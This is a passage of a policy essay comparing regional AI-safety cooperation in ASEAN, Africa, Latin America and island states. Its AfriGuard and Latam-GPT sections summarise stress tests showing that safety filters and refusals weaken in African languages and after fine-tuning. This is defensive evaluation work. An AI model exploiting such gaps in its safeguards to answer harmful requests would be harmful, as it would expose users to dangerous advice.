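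An AI network differs from the regional CERT in several ways that weaken the comparison. Cybersecurity teams had practised together for almost two decades before their shared office opened, and the October 2025 drill was the twentieth in a yearly series. They had counterparts to call in other countries and roughly agreed on what an attack was. Members of an AI network have far fewer counterparts and may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful at all.

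ASEAN also settled the CERT's framework and funding before the team opened, whereas its leaders declared the AI network first and left the funding for later. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Establishment of ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)* (2022) gave a target opening date of 2023 or 2024, which the team met. The public record of the CERT's work since then is mostly about meetings and exercises, and it is unclear whether the team has shortened the response to a real attack. Even if the AI network copied the CERT exactly, it might take years to tell whether it was useful.

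If regional cooperation on AI only leads governments to discuss harms that none of them will stop at home, it will come to resemble the ASEAN haze agreement. This is most likely to happen with fraud, because the states that suffer most from it aren't always the ones that could close the scam compounds.

### The case for going slowly

There are good reasons for ASEAN's method. Governments as different as Singapore's and Myanmar's stay in the same organisation partly because it can't outvote or punish them. Laos has the same veto as Indonesia, which has about 35 times as many people. A rule that every government has accepted is also more likely to survive a change of minister. If ASEAN had insisted on powers of inspection in 2005, its disaster centre might not exist today.

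The AHA Centre is the best evidence for this view. It responded to 31 disasters in seven countries over seven years, according to the ASEAN-ROK Fund's *ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Humanitarian Assistance on Disaster Management (AHA Centre)*. In September 2024, Cyclone Yagi and the monsoon affected more than 5 million people in five ASEAN member states, and the centre ran its second-largest response in a decade. Its team in northern Laos worked with local and UN officials to assess what two flooded districts needed.

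These figures show that the centre works, but they don't measure how much difference it makes. In 2024 it sent relief goods worth a little over $2 million across ASEAN, less than a thousandth of the estimated $2.5 billion in damage the cyclone did to Vietnam's infrastructure. Its value must lie mainly in getting the right people and supplies to the right district sooner, which is hard to measure.

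Disasters are also an unusually easy subject for cooperation, because nobody blames a government for a cyclone and it gains from asking for help. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 230,000 people, and ASEAN signed its disaster treaty seven months later. It then took six more years to open the treaty's coordinating centre. A terrible AI incident might lead governments to sign an agreement just as quickly, but they would still have to train the staff to carry it out.

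The defence of consensus is more convincing on keeping members in ASEAN than on producing results. Indonesia stayed in ASEAN throughout the haze dispute, which was good for the region in many ways but did little to protect people from the smoke. Slow consensus suits work in which every government benefits from taking part, such as training, shared tests and warnings about foreign models. It is much less suited to dealing with fraud and government misuse of AI, which ASEAN would do better to leave mainly to national laws and agreements among the countries most affected.

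### Telling a slow start from a failure

ASEAN AI SAFE isn't very late compared with similar ASEAN bodies. If it took as long as the regional CERT, counting from the ministers' endorsement in January 2025, it would open in 2028 or early 2029. If it took as long as the AHA Centre, counting from the leaders' declaration, it would open in early 2032. Opening that late would be bad for safety, but failing to open by the end of 2026 wouldn't by itself show that the project had failed.

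To be useful, evidence must be much more likely to appear if the network is starting slowly than if it is failing. An opening ceremony is weak evidence by this standard. If one would happen in 90% of slow starts and 70% of failures, someone who initially considered the two equally likely should put the chance of a slow start at only 56% after seeing a ceremony.

A test alert would better distinguish a network that is starting slowly from one that is failing. The secretariat could send every member's contact a fake but realistic warning, without notice, and count the useful replies within 24 hours. Suppose eight or more contacts would reply in 60% of slow starts but only 10% of failures. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then put the chance of a slow start at 86% after seeing that many replies. These probabilities are invented. The exercise would cost almost nothing, and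 the network could run it before it had an office.

The next thing to look for is long-term funding. The CERT had a ten-year funding commitment before it opened, so a similar commitment to the network from Malaysia or a group of members would be a good sign, while a second year of one-off donor workshops would be a bad one. An even better sign, and something the haze agreement never achieved, would be for one government to report an embarrassing failure of its own and another to change a purchase or a safeguard because of it.

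The digital ministers could agree now to close the network if, by January 2029, fewer than eight contacts answer a test alert and no member has reported a failure of its own. They would then move its work and any remaining money to the regional CERT.

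## Africa, Latin America and island states compared

Other regions also depend on foreign AI and have regional bodies that can't give orders. A region is similar to Southeast Asia, for this comparison, if it meets four conditions:

- It imports most of its AI.
- It has many languages that AI handles poorly, or markets too small to interest developers.
- Its states differ widely in capacity.
- Its regional body has little power to compel them.

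*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses the broader term "Global Majority" for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. This grouping is less useful for working out how to test imported AI systems because it includes India, which has considerable AI capabilities of its own.

Africa fits the four conditions best, although on paper the African Union's leaders can decide by a two-thirds majority when they can't reach consensus. Latin America has two dominant languages that AI handles well, and no single body with ASEAN's role. The island states mostly have tiny markets. Many people in the Caribbean speak English, but Papua New Guinea has more than 800 languages.

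### What a common language saves

Language greatly affects the cost of pooling. In the earlier example where adaptation cost each of eleven states $5 million, pooling reduced the $60.5 million total by only $5 million.

Suppose $3 million of each state's adaptation cost goes to language and $2 million to local laws and conditions. If all eleven states speak Spanish, they can share the language work too. The pooled cost falls to 0.5 + 3 + (11 × 2) = $25.5 million, so they save $35 million, seven times as much as they would without sharing the language work.

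The saving is largest for Spanish, but the need there is probably smallest because developers have good commercial reasons to test in it. Kiswahili is a better candidate. It is a national or official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and in the joint test that Vij and colleagues described, models misread some Kiswahili prompts and often mixed English into their answers. An East African test would therefore be cheap to share and would fill a gap.

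### The African Union's plan

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is mostly about using AI for development, but it includes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, a yearly conference on the subject, and an expert group on AI's effects on peace. The centre would analyse risks to digital systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.

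The African Union planned to designate its centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026, review progress in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028. Its Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI on 16 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*. It is unclear whether the African Union has designated the safety centre or held the conference.

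The African Union listed six national AI strategies in 2024. A table in the OECD case study *AI governance in Africa* names 17 countries that had adopted one by April 2026, though it lists Zimbabwe twice and puts Lesotho among both the adopters and the countries still drafting. Some of the apparent growth comes from different counting, because the OECD dates Tunisia's strategy to 2022 and Ghana's to 2023, and the African Union's list included neither. Most African countries still have no strategy, and the OECD found that regulators' technical ability to assess AI risks remains limited.

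The African Union wanted African governments and companies to be the main investors in AI, but it also planned to seek money from foreign partners. In February 2026, its Commission signed a memorandum with Google on AI, cloud infrastructure and related subjects (African Union, 2026). Google may well be a useful partner for training and infrastructure, but it would be a poor choice of funder for a centre that has to test Google's models.

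### Councils and a new safety centre

Africa already has enough organizations offering to convene others on AI. Smart Africa, an alliance whose board includes 42 heads of state, set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council is separate from the African Union, although an African Union commissioner sits on Smart Africa's board. The council's 15 members are seven ministers and eight independent members, including people from the Gates Foundation and the telecoms company Orange, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*.

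The Africa AI Council first met in person in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reported progress on coordinating policy, building capacity and speeding up adoption, but didn't mention safety testing. A council like this can't run a safety test, and nothing suggests that it intends to, but it can persuade ministers to share one.

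A smaller body with a similar name, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, is meant to speak for people such meetings leave out. The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reported that the council has six members, an initial term of two years and support from the Open Society Foundations. It will commission research and advise governments but won't act as a regulator.

Eswatini, a kingdom of just over a million people, went further than either council when it launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre on 27 October 2026. Omelo reported in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the centre aims to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments. Its testing laboratory is still a proposal, so the centre will have to rely on outside assessments until it has one.

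Liz Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, would prefer one regional institute under the African Union. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she argued that most African countries can't build a sophisticated evaluation team of their own, and that existing institutes concentrate on what models can do rather than what happens after they are deployed. She cited the UN's scientific panel on AI, which described machine translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides.

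She is right that a model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still mistranslate a prescription. Her proposal for an institute is less well supported. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but the convention didn't get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2023. An institute might not need a treaty, but 55 governments would still have to agree on where to put it and who pays for it.

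The East African Community, a bloc of eight countries, would be a more practical place to start. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the bloc's ministers were considering a draft regional AI strategy in November 2026. They could add a Kiswahili test of medical and banking chatbots to the strategy, and other regions could copy the test if it works.

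### Kenya's place in the network

Kenya would be the obvious country to lead such a test, because it is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes. Its Communications Authority also runs a sandbox for new AI applications. In the 2025 joint tests, though, others ran the models.

Adan and colleagues used this case to distinguish control over what a test covers and how it is scored from control over the computers, money and model access it needs. They call an arrangement "extractive collaboration" when outsiders control the resources and at least part of the design, and they put Kenya's institute in this group. The term seems harsh for a project that named Kenyan staff as co-authors, though it describes the division of work. The EU's AI Office had the opposite role in the network, since it ran tests that others designed.

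They also examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. The projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for resources were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count an evaluator as independent only if it can repeat and continue its work without a provider's approval. But such dependence is still a practical risk, since a university in Nairobi could lose its free cloud credits shortly before a new model comes out and then be unable to check whether the model still has the faults found last year.

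Querying a public model costs little, so Kenya's institute could insist on running the Kiswahili part of the next joint test itself, on its own account.

### AfriGuard

African researchers have done more on language testing than the official bodies have. Much of this work comes through Masakhane, a grassroots research community that has built open benchmarks covering over 100 African languages since 2018, according to the OECD. A 2025 study cited by The Standard found that major language models supported only 42 of about 2,000 African languages, and only four consistently. Smaller groups, such as the ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, train people and do research on AI safety itself.

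One recent safety evaluation, by Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, covers ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The team built it in five steps:

1. They chose ten categories of harm, using existing lists, companies' policies and advice from two experts on AI governance in Africa.
2. Grok 3, an American model, generated about 500 situations for each language, set in a country where people speak it. Native speakers checked whether the situations were plausible and true to local life.
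3. For each situation, Grok wrote two harmless requests and two harmful ones. A filter therefore can't pass by reacting to the topic alone.
4. Three paid native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe.
5. The team translated everything with Google's software, and native speakers reviewed the results.

The researchers then tested how well commercial models, open models and specialised filters could tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They scored each system with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect system scores 100%, and tossing a coin would score about 50% on a set like this one. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. A hospital in Lagos that used one of these filters to screen questions in Yoruba would get very little protection.

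General-purpose models did better than the filters at this task, but when they had to answer unsafe requests, their replies were often harmless only because they were too poor to be useful. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, found that refusals of harmful prompts fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. Some of the replies that weren't refusals may also have been gibberish rather than dangerous advice. But the gibberish will presumably become fluent advice as models learn these languages, and the safeguards may not improve as quickly.

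Azime and colleagues also trained small filters on their own data that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, which could help a ministry that can't afford a large system. But Grok wrote both the training requests and the test requests, so the filters may have learned its style. Before a clinic relies on one, somebody should test it on questions patients have typed.

AfriGuard also shows how a region can do good work without the support of a rich state. Its two lead researchers belong to Masakhane and work at a German university, and contributors come from Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal, South Africa and elsewhere. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody has a duty to repeat the test next year.

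### Latin America's declarations

Latin American governments have mostly cooperated through ministerial meetings. In October 2023, Chile organised a summit in Santiago with UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF. Around 20 governments from Latin America and the Caribbean backed a declaration on ethical AI there. A year later, Uruguay hosted the next summit in Montevideo, where governments adopted another declaration and a roadmap for regional work.

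The declarations are not binding, like ASEAN's guides, but they have weaker institutional support. ASEAN's digital ministers have a secretariat and a standing working group, so somebody has to account for unfinished tasks at the next meeting. In Latin America, the work has depended more on which government offers to host. It is unclear how much of the Montevideo roadmap governments have carried out.

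None of the ten members of the safety institutes' network is Latin American. Neither of the network's two published joint tests comparing languages included Spanish or Portuguese, the main languages of a region with roughly 660 million people. Both included Kiswahili, which Kenya's institute tested. Membership therefore seems to affect which languages the network tests, even when the member country has few resources.

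### Latam-GPT

Latin America has been more ambitious about building a model. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, led the development of Latam-GPT and launched it in February 2026. Institutions across the region contributed text to give the model better coverage of local history, law and culture than American models have. CENIA built it by further training Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. This costs much less than training a model from scratch.

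Meta's tests of Llama are weak evidence of how safe Latam-GPT is, because CENIA trained Llama further to build it. Further training, even on harmless text, can weaken a model's safeguards because the model loses some of its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. If CENIA instead started from a version of Llama without safeguards, it had to add its own.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a thorough safety test of Latam-GPT. Testers could easily run a first one by giving the same harmful prompts in Spanish to Latam-GPT and to Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1, then having people mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could repeat the test in Portuguese and in Quechua, an Indigenous language that millions of people speak in the Andes. The Quechua test would be the most informative, because a model promoted as representing the region ought to work for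 people whom the large developers ignore.

The project is good evidence that institutions in many Latin American countries can pool data without first signing a treaty. It doesn't show whether they can agree on what is harmful, which is harder. Developing a safety test together would be a sensible way to find out, since Chileans and Brazilians would have to agree on how to score it.

### Brazil's bill and Brazil's leverage

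Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. This version sets stricter duties for riskier systems, requires reports of serious incidents and allows fines of up to R$50 million (about US$9 million) per violation. It is unclear whether the bill has since become law. If it is enacted, neighbours may copy parts of it without having helped write it, as governments often do with EU laws.

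Brazil has already shown that a large market can use older laws to regulate AI companies. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it disobeyed. Meta stopped, even though the fine was trivial for it, and the authority lifted the ban at the end of August after the company agreed to tell users clearly about this use of their data and let them opt out.

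People who want ASEAN to bargain as a bloc hope it will gain this kind of influence. Brazil has it on its own because it has more than 200 million people and a regulator that can act within days. Singapore has skilled testers but a small market, so a developer may cooperate with it for different reasons. The ideal regional partner would have both skilled testers and a large market, but no country in either region has both.

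### The Caribbean: one staff for several governments

A state of 70,000 people can't employ an AI evaluator, an AI lawyer and a cybersecurity team. The official who handles AI there probably also handles broadband, data protection and the government's website. When a regional body sends her a 60-page draft, she has to set aside other work to read it.

UNESCO's Caribbean office and the Broadcasting Commission of Jamaica produced a shared AI policy roadmap that covers resilience, governance, transformation, skills, cultural preservation and sustainability. A small government can adapt it instead of paying a consultant to write a strategy. But like ASEAN's guides, the roadmap doesn't supply anyone who can test a chatbot.

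The region has a better model in telecommunications. In 2000, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines created a joint authority called ECTEL. Its engineers, lawyers and economists assess licence applications and draft common rules for all five states, while the national regulators keep the legal power to decide. Together the five states have only about half a million people, and none is rich enough to subsidise the others.

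The same arrangement could work for AI. Three evaluators in Saint Lucia could test the chatbots that five health ministries want to buy, and each minister would still decide what to buy. The evaluators would need only one set of questions in English, plus some in the islands' creoles. Funding the work would be harder because ECTEL can rely on fees from the telecoms industry, while AI companies generally don't need a licence to operate. The ministries could instead add a small testing charge to each AI contract.

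### The Pacific: help from a larger neighbour

In November 2022, a cyberattack disabled Vanuatu's government network. Officials had to use private email accounts, phones and paper, and most services took weeks to restore. Australia sent specialists to help. Vanuatu has about 300,000 people, too few to justify keeping its own team of such specialists on standby.

Pacific governments also set up a network in 2018, with Australian support, through which cybersecurity officials share warnings. They could use it for AI incidents without building anything new. Australia and New Zealand are members of the region's main political body, the Pacific Islands Forum, and Australia belongs to the network of safety institutes. So the Pacific, unlike Africa or Latin America, has rich members with technical standing.

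Australia's relationship with the island states is more lopsided than Singapore's with ASEAN. Singapore is rich but can't dominate Indonesia and Vietnam, which are far larger. Australia has more people than all the island states together and has strategic interests in the region, so its priorities might easily become the Forum's. The island states would also depend on what Australia knows. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, so Port Vila would presumably have heard later still. A standing promise to pass any AI incident warning to the Forum's members within 24 hours would require very little of Australia.

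Safety testing in its own language is the one task a small state can't leave to a neighbour. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so no company will earn enough there to justify testing in Tuvaluan. The government may do better to keep chatbots out of risky uses in that language. For medical questions, a nurse could read the chatbot's answer in English and explain it to the patient in Tuvaluan.

### The regions side by side

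| | Southeast Asia | Africa | Latin America | Island states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Malaysia and Singapore | African Union and Smart Africa | Chile and Uruguay, with UNESCO and CAF | UNESCO and a Jamaican agency in the Caribbean, Australia and New Zealand in the Pacific |
| Testbed | Singapore's assurance sandbox, Vietnam's legal one | Kenya's sandbox; Senegal's was not yet operating in early 2026 | National schemes, with no common one evident | Unclear |
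| Shared evaluation | Singapore leads joint tests and invites its neighbours | Kenya contributes to joint tests, Masakhane builds benchmarks | No country in the safety institutes' network | Australia is in the network, but the island states aren't |
| Jointly written rules | Voluntary guides and a binding digital pact | Continental strategy, East African draft | Ministerial declarations and a roadmap | Caribbean roadmap, ECTEL's telecoms rules |
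| Funding | Largely Singapore, with some foreign help | Grants, foreign partners and thin national budgets | National budgets and CAF | Donors and larger neighbours, industry fees for ECTEL |
| Main obstacle | Consensus among very unequal states | Outside control of resources, and overlapping bodies | No permanent regional body for AI | Too few staff |

### What other regions can copy

Testing methods are easy to reuse in other regions. A team in Nairobi can download Singapore's testing software, count incomprehensible answers separately, and have two people mark each answer, all without needing permission. It can also publish case studies, as Singapore does. Southeast Asia should also learn from Africa and the Caribbean. AfriGuard's paired safe and unsafe requests would improve a Khmer or Burmese test, and ECTEL is a better model for Brunei, Laos and Timor-Leste than anything in ASEAN.

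A network of incident contacts is equally easy to copy. A list of names, a common form and an occasional test alert work about as well in Africa as in Southeast Asia, though keeping 55 contacts up to date will take more work than keeping eleven.

A network that depends on a host is harder to transfer to another region, and money is only part of the reason. Singapore gives ASEAN's cybersecurity team about $1 million a year, which would come to about $18,000 each if the African Union's 55 members split it equally. But all 55 governments would have to approve their share every year, and some would pay late, whereas Singapore could commit to a decade of funding in one decision.

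Other regions also cannot quickly reproduce Singapore's access to developers. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with Singapore because it has a capable team, a good business environment and money to invest. A memorandum between Anthropic and the African Union might produce much less than an identically worded one with Singapore, because the African Union has no testers to send.

Much of what seems to be ASEAN's achievement in AI safety is Singapore's. Without Singapore, Southeast Asia would lose its main drafter, its only seat in the network of institutes and most of its shared testing. It would still have Vietnam's law, Thailand's new centre and, if it has opened, Malaysia's network. It would then look a lot like Africa, except that Africa has Kenya in the network of institutes and, in Masakhane, probably a stronger independent research community. A region that copies ASEAN's declarations but has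 no equivalent of Singapore shouldn't expect the same results.

### Substitutes for a Singapore

As an alternative, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, suggested in September 2026 that BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, create a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*). Brazil, Indonesia, Egypt and Ethiopia are also members, so the mechanism could connect three of the regions compared here. It would have access to money, engineers and several large markets.

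China is also a member, and it builds many of the models that such a body would have to test. The body would be credible only if evaluators in Brazil or South Africa could publish a bad result about a Chinese model without China's agreement. The same goes for any American-funded body and American models. Ramaphosa's proposal would gain early credibility if the group published its first results on a Chinese and an American system together.

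A few willing countries could also share the role. Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt could each pay $250,000 a year for ten years and open the results to everyone else, which would equal what Singapore gives the cybersecurity team. Brazil, Chile and Uruguay could do the same in Latin America, where Brazil would supply the legal pressure and Chile would bring its experience from Latam-GPT. Each country might wait for the others to go first, so a development bank could offer to match their contributions only if all of them sign.

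This would take longer than relying on an established leader like Singapore, since a new team needs years to earn developers' trust. It would also spread control more evenly. A Nigerian official, for example, could help choose the first test instead of just being invited to it. For regions that have to start small, the best first purchase is probably a private set of test questions in a language that several neighbours share, because they can rent computers and borrow software, but nobody else is likely to write the questions for them.
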